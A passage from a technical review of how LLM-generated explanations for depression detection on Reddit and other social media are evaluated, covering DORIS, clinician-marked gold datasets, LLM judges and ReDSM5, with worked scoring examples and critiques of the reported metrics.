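The three graders accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the explanations, an average of 68%. All three accepted 86 (41%) and all three rejected 25 (12%). They disagreed on the other 98. A majority rejected 55 (26%). Although the graders had trained together, these counts give a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.29. The rate of unsupported rationales in this study therefore depends considerably on who grades the explanations.

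Quotation rules out most fabricated evidence, but it still allows the other errors. From the invented post about the band player, a system could extract "when my sister was suicidal", which is an accurate quotation but concerns the wrong person and the wrong time. The graders rejected one explanation taken from a post by someone who kept thinking about another person's death. The explanation was close to the topic of suicide but gave no information about the symptom.

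Relevance is also a loose standard. All three graders accepted as relevant an explanation from a post whose writer wants to start a business one moment and cash in a retirement account to travel the next. This might be indecision, but a clinician might equally ask about mania, one of the DSM-5 exclusions. Neither the system nor the graders had to name a symptom, so the grade does not show which one the graders had in mind.

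The prompt for the conversational models was even looser. Information about a symptom counted whether it was "on the positive or negative side", so the band player's enjoyment of practice would qualify as information about loss of pleasure. A positive label under that instruction doesn't mean the writer has any symptom.

The figure of 209 exactly matches the number of positive posts that WT5 labeled correctly, so the graders apparently saw none of its false alarms (roughly 50, estimated from its accuracy). No one graded the separate explainer, so the expert results cannot settle how the two designs compare.

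### DORIS, step by step

Lan and colleagues mix the two designs in their system, DORIS. A language model reads the posts and writes the justification, but a conventional classifier makes the decision, based on a user's history instead of a single post. They had good reason not to let the language model decide, since ChatGPT had a recall of 0.71 but a precision of 0.09 when they asked it directly. Because 5% of the users in their data were depressed, ChatGPT must have flagged about 40% of all users.

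Consider how DORIS handles a post by someone who wants to hide somewhere and cry.

1. An embedding model compares the post with nine templates, one for each DSM-5 symptom, made up of phrases such as "I have lost interest". Only the posts with the highest average similarity go on to the language model. The rest count as having no symptoms.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the post and a lettered list of the nine symptoms, and answers with the letters that apply. Here it answers A, for depressed mood, which becomes the row (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). DORIS then averages the rows over all of the user's posts. For someone with 70 posts, this one adds 1/70, or about 0.014, to the score for depressed mood.
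3. A second filter picks out posts high in anger, disgust, anxiety, happiness or sadness. GPT-3.5 summarises them, with their dates, as a "mood course". DORIS averages the embedding of this summary with the embeddings of the selected posts.
4. DORIS also averages the embeddings of all the user's posts, to keep information that the filters removed.
5. A gradient-boosted tree classifier takes the nine symptom scores and the sum of the two embedding averages. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and its output is "depressed" or "normal".
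6. GPT-3.5 receives the mood course, the posts with symptoms, the names of those symptoms and the verdict. The prompt asks it to explain the verdict.

The second step uses the DSM-5 symptom list, but the classifier cannot check the DSM-5 rule that five symptoms must fall within the same two weeks, because averaging over the whole history discards the dates. Some templates are also loose. The one for psychomotor change includes being anxious, irritable and emotionally unstable, none of which is the observable restlessness or slowing that DSM-5 requires.

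### How much the symptom scores matter

Lan and colleagues used SWDD, a Chinese dataset, and kept 1,000 users who had not disclosed a diagnosis but whom experts had judged very likely to be depressed, along with 19,000 others. The researchers removed one kind of input at a time from the classifier to find out what each contributed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.05 on these data.

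| System | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| DORIS, complete | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| Without symptom scores | 0.687 | 0.774 |
| Without mood course | 0.742 | 0.793 |
| Without post history | 0.720 | 0.782 |
| Mood2Content, the best rival | 0.711 | 0.777 |
| ChatGPT, asked directly | 0.156 | 0.077 |

The paper gives 0.7596 as both the precision and the F1 of the complete system. Since the recall is 0.79, one of those two figures must be wrong, but either way about a quarter of the users DORIS flagged were false alarms.

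Removing the symptom scores lowered performance the most, which is fair evidence that they affect the decisions. When a DORIS justification cites symptoms, it therefore refers to information the classifier used. Bao and colleagues' design doesn't assure this because its explainer is separate. However, the DORIS classifier kept most of its performance without the symptom scores, so the embeddings must carry much of the same information. The removal test also measures only average performance over many users, so for any one user the symptom scores may have determined the classification or made no difference.

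The model that writes the justification does not receive the trees, the classifier's confidence or the weight of any input, so it cannot determine which inputs led to the decision. Suppose the trees flagged a user mainly because the embeddings resembled those of other depressed users, and three of the user's 70 posts had symptom labels. The justification would cite those three posts, because they are the evidence in the prompt. It may also overstate the role of the mood course, which is prominent in the prompt. If 14 posts pass the emotion filter, the mood summary makes up only one-fifteenth of the average that the classifier uses.

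### The one published justification

In the 2024 version of the paper, Lan and colleagues evaluate the justifications using a single case, which they call rational. No clinician graded it, and they report no scores for the justifications overall.

The example user's posts run from April to July 2015. The printed posts are labeled for psychomotor agitation (April 30), depressed mood (May 8 and July 22), and weight loss (July 10). The weight loss label is well supported, since the writer mentions not dieting. The agitation label is based on a self-report of restlessness. GPT-3.5's justification adds a desire for isolation, which is not a DSM-5 symptom, and describes the low mood as persistent, although the two posts labeled for it are almost eleven weeks apart.

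The justification also presents the spread of symptoms over several months as a sign of sustained illness, "warranting a diagnosis of depression". But DSM-5 requires the symptoms to occur together within the same two weeks, so the spread weakens the case for a diagnosis. No two-week stretch of the printed posts contains more than two symptoms. The full history may contain more, but the justification moves from symptoms to diagnosis without mentioning the requirement. The prompt encouraged this by supplying the verdict, as did the prompt used to create MentaLLaMA's training data.

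### What a clinician can do with the output

Bao and colleagues want their systems to support clinicians, who would validate each prediction before acting on it. They argue that symptoms from an established questionnaire make the output easier to interpret and trust. DORIS gives the reader more to check, because it outputs the labeled posts as well as the justification. A clinician who sees "psychomotor agitation" beside a post about feeling restless can quickly reject the label. The same error would take much longer to find if the system gave only a verdict and a paragraph of prose.

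This checks grounding and alignment with the criteria, and it works whether or not the explanation is faithful to the decision. Bao and colleagues define explainability as how well people can understand the reasons behind a decision. But a clinician who agrees with the quoted evidence may be agreeing with a reason the classifier never used.

DORIS would at least let a developer test directly whether a symptom label affected an individual user's verdict. If a clinician rejected the agitation label, the developer could set it to zero, run the classifier again and see whether the verdict changed. The post's embedding also feeds the other inputs, so a second run would have to leave out the post altogether. Lan and colleagues removed whole groups of inputs but did not report this kind of test for individual users.

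## Matching explanations to passages and symptoms marked by clinicians

Most graders in the studies so far read a finished explanation and judged how good it was. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, instead had clinicians mark the evidence and symptoms in each post, then used a program to compare the models' explanations with those marks. Bao and colleagues had already compared quotations with marked spans, but only for systems that quote a passage without naming a symptom. Scoring another model with this method takes little extra work because the clinicians only have to mark the posts once.

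### The 1,017 posts and the twelve categories

The dataset has 1,017 public English posts, selected because they showed emotional distress or disclosed something personal. The posts are 20 to 180 words long and average about 91. Clinical psychologists and other licensed mental health professionals highlighted the spans that expressed or strongly implied a symptom, keeping each as short as they could. They also marked which of twelve symptom categories were present in each post.

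The clinicians marked 2.4 symptoms per post on average. The most common were suicidal thoughts or self-harm (56.5% of posts), depressed mood (55.8%) and hopelessness about the future (35.2%). Changes in appetite appeared in only 3.4%. Bolegave and Bhattacharya acknowledge that such marks are subjective but do not report how many clinicians took part or how often they agreed. Experts can differ widely, as Bao and colleagues' graders did.

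Nine of the twelve categories correspond to the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. The other three, social withdrawal, hopelessness, and sensitivity to rejection or criticism, are not separate DSM-5 symptoms. The criteria reprinted by UpToDate mention feeling hopeless only as an example of depressed mood, along with feeling sad or empty. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, lists hopelessness separately. Someone who feels hopeless, avoids friends and takes criticism badly could therefore fit three of the twelve categories but have only one DSM-5 symptom.

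Hopelessness accounts for about one in seven of the clinicians' symptom marks, so its overlap with depressed mood affects the scores. A model that follows DSM-5 and treats a hopeless remark as depressed mood can lose credit twice, for missing hopelessness and for naming a category the clinicians did not select. One of the study's two prompts makes this more likely because its definition of depressed mood includes hopelessness.

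### How the combined score works

Each explanation gets three scores.

- *Span recall* is the share of the clinicians' spans that appear in the explanation. The program looks for the exact words and also accepts close matches, to allow for small changes in wording.
- *Symptom F1* compares the symptoms in the explanation with those that the clinicians selected. The program finds the symptoms by searching the explanation for keywords.
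- The *coherence score* is a rating from 1 to 5 by an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, which receives the post and the explanation but not the clinicians' marks.

The combined score is a weighted sum:

Quality = 0.3 × span recall + 0.4 × symptom F1 + 0.3 × (coherence ÷ 5)

Bolegave and Bhattacharya set the weights with clinical experts, who considered accurate symptoms the most useful part of an explanation for deciding what to do next. The experts thought spans and coherence were slightly less important than symptoms, and as important as each other. For spans, the researchers preferred recall because they wanted to know whether a model captures the full range of signs that clinicians find. That is reasonable for screening, where missing a suicidal remark is usually worse than quoting an irrelevant sentence.

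However, span recall measures only how much of the clinicians' evidence an explanation includes. It does not test grounding, because the score does not fall when the explanation adds evidence the clinicians did not mark. It also does not test whether the explanation is faithful to the decision, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya call it a measure of faithfulness.

Suppose clinicians mark one span of a post as evidence of poor sleep and another as evidence of fatigue. A model then writes a fluent explanation that quotes both spans and names both symptoms, but also names loss of interest and worthlessness, for which the post has no evidence.

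- Span recall is 2/2 = 1.00.
- Symptom precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and symptom recall is 2/2 = 1.00, so F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 / (0.50 + 1.00) = 0.67.
- Coherence is 5/5 = 1.00.
- The combined score is 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.87.

Half of the symptoms in this explanation are unsupported, and they reduce its score by only 0.13. The best model in the study scored 0.72.

### Near-perfect coherence, mediocre symptoms

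Bolegave and Bhattacharya tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the zero-shot prompt, they gave the model the twelve categories and asked it to decide whether the post showed signs of depression and, if so, to explain why. In the few-shot prompt, they added definitions of the categories and four invented posts with example explanations. Gemini has no zero-shot result because its answers did not follow the expected format.

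| Model | Prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence (of 5) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Zero-shot | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1 | Few-shot | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few-shot | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Few-shot | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

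The models' explanations scored between 4.93 and 4.99 out of 5 for coherence, although the models quoted only about half of the passages that clinicians marked and their F1 score for matching the clinicians' symptoms was about 0.6. If the judge gave whole-number ratings, an average of 4.93 means that at least 93% of the explanations scored 5.

This gap is surprising because coherence covered more than style. The instructions also asked the judge whether the explanation ties phrases "clearly and correctly" to depressive symptoms, so wrong symptoms should have lowered the rating. Either the judge rarely noticed them or it gave them little weight. For some posts, it may also have had a defensible reading that differed from the clinicians'.

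The coherence ratings are so similar that they add almost the same amount, just under 0.30, to every combined score. This inflates the totals without helping to distinguish the models. If coherence were left out and the other two weights were scaled up to compensate, the combined scores would range from 0.53 to 0.60.

A symptom F1 of 0.6 is hard to interpret by itself. A model could score 0.6 by finding every marked symptom while 57% of the symptoms it names are wrong, or by naming no wrong symptoms but finding only 43% of the marked ones. Someone worried about unsupported rationales would much prefer the second model. Bolegave and Bhattacharya do not report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell from their results how often the models named symptoms that the clinicians had not marked.

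The F1 scores look even weaker against a simple baseline. Given the frequencies above, a program that ignored the post and always named suicidal thoughts, depressed mood and hopelessness would get an average of 1.475 symptoms right per post, where an average of 2.4 were marked. Its F1, pooled over all posts, would be 2 × 1.475 / (3 + 2.4) = 0.55, the same as GPT-4.1's zero-shot result, and even Gemini's 0.63 is not far above that. Bolegave and Bhattacharya scored each post separately, which could shift the baseline somewhat.

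The few-shot prompt helped less than Bolegave and Bhattacharya had expected. GPT-4.1's symptom F1 rose, but its span recall fell from 0.618 to 0.578, and Claude's results barely changed. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the models to copy a style instead of searching the post thoroughly. They also note that zero-shot explanations were often longer and covered more depressive phrases.

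Span recall is easy to raise by writing more, since an explanation that copied out the whole post would score 1.00. If it also named all twelve categories for a post with two marked symptoms, its symptom F1 would be only 0.29. The two measures together would still add 0.41 to its combined score, about the same as for GPT-4.1 (0.41) and Gemini (0.42) under the few-shot prompt. Only the judge, which is told to consider concision, could penalise it further.

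The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Gemini leads GPT-4.1 by 0.01, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya give no margins of error. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random, so another run could give slightly different scores.

### One post, five explanations

Bolegave and Bhattacharya print all five kinds of explanation for one post. The post's writer used to be "highly functional" but can now barely function, goes days without eating, wonders how to get any work done, and believes something is very wrong with their brain. The writer also feels "not meant for this world" and asks how anyone keeps living like this.

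The clinicians marked five spans and selected five symptoms: changes in appetite, worthlessness or guilt, difficulty concentrating, suicidal thoughts, and hopelessness. All five explanations quote all five spans, so this post is easier than most. The table compares the symptoms using a hand count of the categories each explanation names.

| Explanation | Categories named | Also marked by clinicians | Not marked by clinicians | F1 |
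|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 6 | 4 | Fatigue, loss of interest | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 5 | 4 | Fatigue | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 5 | 4 | Loss of interest | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 8 | 5 | Fatigue, psychomotor change, depressed mood | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, few-shot | 7 | 5 | Fatigue, depressed mood | 0.83 |

The explanations name 31 symptoms, nine of which the clinicians did not mark. Seven of those nine are based at least partly on the sentence about barely functioning, which different explanations cite as evidence of fatigue, loss of interest or psychomotor slowing. That sentence is better evidence of impairment than of any of DSM-5's nine symptoms of depression.

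GPT-4.1's few-shot explanation cites this sentence as evidence that the writer no longer finds meaning or pleasure in activities. The quotation is genuine, but the post doesn't mention pleasure, so the rationale is unsupported. The scoring can't detect this mismatch directly, because the dataset lists spans and symptoms separately and doesn't record which span supports which symptom. The quotation gets full credit for span recall whatever symptom the model assigns to it. The wrong symptom lowers F1 only if the clinicians didn't mark that symptom anywhere else in the post.

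The two "depressed mood" labels count as errors here, but they are easier to defend because despair about the future could support depressed mood under DSM-5. The clinicians' five categories raise the same difficulty. Only four are separate DSM-5 symptoms, and neither of the two core symptoms is among them. If hopelessness counts as depressed mood, the post has five symptoms, including a core one, which would meet the count in Criterion A but not the timing requirements. If it doesn't, the post does not meet that count. Claude's zero-shot explanation nevertheless includes the claim that the post has "multiple core symptoms of clinical depression", although neither core symptom is mentioned in it.

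Bolegave and Bhattacharya interpret these examples more favorably. They write that few-shot explanations were generally more accurate and often picked up subtle symptoms such as psychomotor retardation. But the clinicians had not marked psychomotor retardation in this post, so Gemini made an error by the study's own standard when it added that symptom. They also write that few-shot prompting significantly improved clinical validity, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's almost identical scores under the two prompts.

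### Keywords and genuine quotations

Keyword matching also causes errors because a careful explanation often names a symptom in order to reject it. The sound rationale about the band player does this twice, noting that the suicidal thoughts were the sister's and that enjoying band practice counts against loss of interest. A simple keyword search would find three symptoms in it, of which only poor sleep is correct, and would give it an F1 of 0.50 although it contains no mistake. Bolegave and Bhattacharya do not describe any handling of negation, and without it a model would score better by never discussing evidence against a symptom.

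The opposite check to span recall is whether everything the model quotes occurs in the post. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) describes a system that uses this check when filling in the BDI-II from a person's Reddit history. The language model Gemma 3 extracts short first-person passages for each symptom, and a program deletes any passage that does not match the post word for word, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks.

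Deleting invented quotations still left some genuine ones that didn't support the symptom assigned to them. Gemma 3 assigned "they get really violent" to agitation, but the writer worked at a clinic and was describing children there. It assigned a modest disclaimer in a discussion of tax advice to worthlessness, and "Punished for our sins", from a conversation about theology, to feeling punished. The prompt had included an instruction to leave out other people's experiences and general discussion. Manduru and Domeniconi therefore added a second step, in which the model receives the selected passages again with their full posts and judges whether they describe the writer's own state.

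They also report precision, which Bolegave and Bhattacharya do not. On 144 examples from BDI-Sen that each had several marked symptoms, the extraction step had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.40. About a third of the symptoms it named were not ones the annotators had marked, even though each came with a real quotation.

### GPT-4.1 as its own judge

GPT-4.1 rated the coherence of its own explanations and those of the two competing models. Bolegave and Bhattacharya acknowledge that an LLM judge may be biased or miss clinically incorrect reasoning, but they do not compare GPT-4.1's ratings with human ratings.

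Newer models tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors, and each model then ranked and scored all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Their scores were less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 5, one model rated its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, and another rated its own 0.75 points lower.

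GPT-4.1 gave scores rather than rankings, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. It rated its own few-shot explanations highest, but by at most 0.05 points, which changes the combined score by only 0.003. With the zero-shot prompt, it rated Claude's explanations slightly above its own. Self-preference therefore can't explain the order of the models in the combined ranking.

A bigger problem is that the ratings vary little. In *Play Favorites* (2025), too, the average scores that language models gave one another were mostly between 0.90 and 1.00 out of 1. The paper attributes this to high-quality answers, but warns that without an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, researchers can mistake real differences in quality for bias. The human marks in Bolegave and Bhattacharya's data suggest that many explanations with top ratings for coherence gave the wrong symptoms.

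### Newer models

The results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement date as February 19, 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. Google scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down on December 1, 2026, according to the independent tracker page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. No one appears to have published scores for newer models on the 1,017 posts.

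The closest later test is Chen's *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 706 posts from each of two Reddit datasets. The models marked each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and had to quote the post word for word for each symptom they marked present. Between 97.7% and 100% of the two larger models' quotations appeared exactly in the post. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 92.4% on one dataset and 80.9% on the other.

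Invented quotations are therefore rare in strong recent models, at least when the prompt demands exact words. Chen calls the extraction "faithful" on this basis, but the check covers only whether the quoted words appear in the source text. The datasets label severity but not individual symptoms, so they can't be used to check whether a quotation supports the symptom it is paired with.

The number of symptoms a model reports also depends on the prompt. When Chen lowered the threshold for marking a symptom present, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported 60% more symptoms in the same posts, an average of 0.72 per post instead of 0.45. Bolegave and Bhattacharya's zero-shot prompt doesn't specify how strong the evidence for a symptom must be. With a stricter prompt, the same three models might have reported fewer unsupported symptoms, but perhaps also missed more real ones.

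## ReDSM5: a psychologist's written reasons and a psychiatrist's audit

For ReDSM5, Bao and colleagues had a licensed psychologist write a reason for every label in 1,484 Reddit posts. The clinicians in Bolegave and Bhattacharya's study had marked passages and symptoms without writing down their reasons. Some of the psychologist's reasons explain why a sentence is *not* evidence of a symptom, and researchers can compare a model's rationales with them all. Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) later trained a model on the same data in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, and a psychiatrist graded its explanations, including some for wrong decisions.

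### How the psychologist worked

The posts come from an older collection, *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023). For that collection, 37 search systems ranked 3.8 million Reddit sentences by relevance to each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms, and three people then judged 21,580 of the top-ranked ones. A sentence counted as relevant only if it was on topic and gave information about the writer's own state. "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting for me right now" counted for loss of energy, but a general remark about electrolytes and energy did not.

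Bao and colleagues call these three people clinical experts. According to Pérez and Parapar, only one had a background in psychology, and the other two were computer scientists. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the usual minimum for reliable labels is 0.667.

To build ReDSM5, Bao and colleagues recovered the full posts that the sentences came from. A fourth annotator, the licensed psychologist, read each post on a web page that highlighted the old BDI-II labels and listed the DSM-5 criteria. The psychologist could discard the old labels, and marked each sentence that supported or contradicted one of the nine symptoms. The highlighting saved work but could have drawn attention away from symptoms in other sentences. No second clinician annotated the posts, so we can't tell how often another expert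 would have chosen differently.

The psychologist's reasons are short. In one post that Li and colleagues reprint, the writer has more trouble sleeping than before and now relies on sleeping pills. The psychologist wrote that this may indicate a sleep disturbance, which corresponds to insomnia or hypersomnia in DSM-5. Here the psychologist cites the evidence, names the criterion and is suitably cautious.

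The reason also covers only one sentence of the post. Earlier, the writer describes feeling really good and full of energy for two or three months after starting "it". If "it" was a drug, a clinician would have to consider Criterion C, which excludes episodes caused by substances. The clinician might also ask about hypomania because of the burst of energy. The psychologist mentions neither possibility in the three reasons printed for this post. A model trained on such reasons can learn to recognise individual symptoms, but not to apply the whole diagnostic rule.

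Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, counted 2,058 annotations in the data file. Of these, 1,539 mark a symptom as present and 427 mark one as absent. The other 92 are "special cases", which Li and colleagues describe as psychologically relevant content outside the nine symptoms.

The 427 absent labels are hard negatives with reasons attached, which a test of unsupported rationales needs. They are also useful for training. Rizwan and colleagues left them out when training a symptom classifier, which then gave high scores to many tweets with no symptom language, so they had to add strict filters.

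Bao and colleagues report an average of 1.39 symptoms per post, but this looks too high. Dividing all 2,058 annotations, including those for absent symptoms, by the number of posts gives that figure. The frequencies they list for the nine symptoms add up to 1,292, or 0.87 per post. Even among posts with at least one symptom, the average is 1.18, far below the five that DSM-5 requires for an episode.

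### The 392 posts without a DSM-5 symptom

Rizwan and colleagues found at least one present symptom in 1,092 posts. The other 392 had come up as relevant only under the BDI-II, which Bao and colleagues attribute to its broader scope. That would explain why a post about crying or feeling punished is among them, since only the BDI-II treats these as separate symptoms.

It probably doesn't explain all of them. The earlier annotators judged single sentences, while the psychologist had the whole post. "I haven't slept in days" is evidence of a sleep problem on its own, but not if the next line shows that a character in a game is speaking. The most distinctive words in the 392 posts were names and niche terms, which Bao and colleagues associate with gaming, fandom and hobbies. In these posts, third-person singular pronouns made up 30% of all personal pronouns, compared with 19–24% in posts with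 the various symptoms, and half of the verbs were in the past tense. Some of the old labels may therefore have rested on sentences about other people, past events or fiction. Others were probably mistakes, since the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

A rationale that cites crying as a symptom would be graded right under the BDI-II but wrong under DSM-5, while one that mistakes a game character for the writer would be wrong under both. Bao and colleagues don't break down the 392 posts by cause, so a model's errors on them could be of either kind. The psychologist's annotations could help separate the two kinds. The data file covers 1,477 posts, which means 385 of the 392 have at least one sentence marked as an absent symptom or a special case.

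### Gemma 3 and the psychologist's reasons

Bao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model Google released in 2025, on the dataset. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, put examples from the rest in the prompt and had Gemma write rationales in the psychologist's format. They scored the rationales in two ways, separately from any decision about which symptoms a post contained.

To measure similarity, Bao and colleagues embedded each rationale and the psychologist's reason with a model called nomic-embed-text, then calculated the cosine between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The mean was 0.78. They compare this with a threshold of 0.75 taken from Sentence-BERT, another family of embedding models, and conclude that most of Gemma's rationales are near-paraphrases of the psychologist's reasons. This doesn't follow, because a mean above 0.75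 does not guarantee that most individual values are above it, and a threshold for one embedding model may not suit another.

They also used an LLM judge, the much smaller DeepSeek-R1 8B, which scored clinical accuracy, coverage and clarity. The total was a weighted sum:

Score = 0.40 × clinical accuracy + 0.30 × coverage + 0.30 × clarity

Bao and colleagues conclude from the mean score of 0.62 out of 1 that the rationales are "clinically adequate in most cases". But they set no cut-off for adequacy and do not report the three parts separately. With these weights, a rationale with full marks for coverage and clarity but zero for clinical accuracy would score 0.60, nearly the same as the mean. In a more plausible case, clarity was close to perfect, as it usually is in text from a language model, and accuracy and coverage averaged about 0.46.

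### Similar words, opposite judgements

Suppose a post contains a sentence about sleeping pills, and the psychologist writes:

> The writer has trouble sleeping and relies on pills, which is consistent with the sleep symptom in DSM-5.

A model writes:

> The writer had trouble sleeping and relied on pills, which is not consistent with the sleep symptom in DSM-5.

The two sentences differ mainly by two verb endings and a "not", but the symptom is present according to the psychologist's reason and absent according to the model's. "Insomnia, since this person needs medication to drop off" expresses the same clinical judgement as the psychologist's reason but shares almost none of its words. A good measure would rate it closer to the psychologist's reason than the model's sentence is.

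Embedding models often get such cases wrong. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the headline. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

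Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs. Even among pairs that people had rated at least 0.8, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was only 77% of the time. The pattern also appears when researchers grade answers against a reference. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the embedding of a reference answer was very close to that of its negation. Medical training alone does not fix this, since three biomedical models in *No means ‘No’* gave sentences and their negations similarities of about 0.99.

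None of these tests used nomic-embed-text, so it is unknown how much the problem affects Gemma's 0.78. But about a fifth of the annotations in ReDSM5 concern absent symptoms, and a rationale that gives the wrong verdict on one of them could still closely resemble the psychologist's reason.

### An encoder that proposes and a model that checks

Li and colleagues designed their system around the difference between topic and evidence. They worked with single sentences and left out the special cases and 47 sentences with more than one symptom, which makes the task somewhat easier than reading ordinary posts. They held out 324 sentences for the final test, and no post had sentences in both the training and test sets.

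Take a sentence from their example: "I'm already happy with who I am and what I do."

1. An encoder, a small model that turns the sentence into an embedding, gives it a score for each of the nine symptoms. The highest score goes to worthlessness, presumably because the sentence is about how the writer sees themselves.
2. A language model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, receives the sentence, the full post, the proposed symptom and a short definition of it. It first records whether the symptom is present or absent.
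3. In the same output, it checks that judgement against the definition and keeps or changes it. Here the final answer is "absent".
4. It then writes an explanation, which is that the sentence expresses a positive self-perception and is therefore not indicative of worthlessness.

The encoder picked the annotated symptom for 93% of the 324 test sentences and took less than half a second to process them all. But the checker can only accept or reject the encoder's proposal, so it cannot replace a wrong symptom with the right one.

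The prompt asks for an explanation that supports the final answer and forbids any mention of the technical decision process. The model writes this explanation after the final answer, so it justifies a decision already written. The initial judgement comes before the final answer and could influence it, but it is just a 0 or a 1, with no reasons. The code that records the result of the check comes after the final answer. The study doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful to the decision.

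The definitions given to the checker, which appear in an appendix, are looser than the official DSM-5 wording that the paper prints in a table. DSM-5 requires psychomotor change that others can observe, while the checker's definition also allows "restlessness, or difficulty initiating physical actions". DSM-5's loss of interest in nearly all activities becomes reduced interest in enjoyable ones, and harsh self-blame is enough for worthlessness. Under the prompt, brief, mild or implicit expressions can also count. An explanation could therefore match the checker's definition exactly and still not meet the DSM-5 criterion.

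### Accepting symptoms that are absent

Li and colleagues first tested the checker alone. They gave it the psychologist's annotated symptom as the candidate, so it only had to decide whether that symptom was present or absent. In the run they show in detail, it accepted 224 of the 244 symptoms that were present, but also 51 of the 80 that were absent (64%). For each of those 51, it would have explained why the sentence was evidence of the symptom.

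The overall accuracy of 78% doesn't show this. Three-quarters of the test sentences have the symptom, so a program that always answered "present" would be 75% accurate. The training data have about the same balance, so the checker probably learned to accept.

Li and colleagues tested whether the definition helps by training versions of the checker with and without it. F1 for absent symptoms measures how well each version recognizes that a symptom is absent. The figures for fine-tuned versions are averages over three training runs. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

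| Version | Accuracy | F1, absent | F1, present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no definition | 0.766 | 0.461 | 0.851 |
| Fine-tuned, definition only | 0.770 | 0.404 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuned, definition and self-check | 0.780 | 0.453 | 0.862 |
| Same model without fine-tuning | 0.710 | 0.472 | 0.800 |
| Always "present" | 0.753 | 0 | 0.859 |

Adding the definition alone lowered F1 for absent symptoms from 0.461 to 0.404. Li and colleagues suggest that a definition may make the model more likely to accept candidates, perhaps because it makes a match easier to find. Written guidelines have reduced false alarms in other work, so the content of the added text may matter. However, the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and none of the differences between the three fine-tuned versions was statistically significant (p = 0.63 to 0.97 in tests on the average of the two F1 scores).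 The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the definition helps or harms performance.

Li and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that self-checking against the definition makes the model accept fewer spurious symptoms. That is true only in comparison with the version that had the definition but no self-check. The version with neither rejected absent symptoms slightly better than the complete version did. The model without fine-tuning rejected them best, but it also rejected many more symptoms that were present.

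When the encoder supplied the candidates, accuracy was 73% over ten possible answers (the nine symptoms and "no symptom"). A single model trained to do everything at once reached 70%, and that difference wasn't significant either.

### Why 0.597 and 0.78 are not comparable

Li and colleagues also compared their system's explanations with the psychologist's reasons. The mean cosine similarity was 0.597, and only 3.5% of the explanations exceeded the threshold of 0.75. In their abstract, they describe the rationales as "matching expert-authored annotations", which overstates this result.

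This figure is not directly comparable with Gemma's 0.78, so the two don't show that a general model with a few examples beats a specialised one. Li and colleagues used Sentence-BERT embeddings, not nomic-embed-text, and embedding models differ greatly in the range of scores they give. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. The share of pairs that reached 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the models, while people rated only 24.5% of the pairs that high.

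The embedding models in Tacheny's test ranked the pairs about equally well, so the problem is that their cosine scores are on different scales. Cosine scores can be used to compare two sets of rationales only if the same embedding model scores both.

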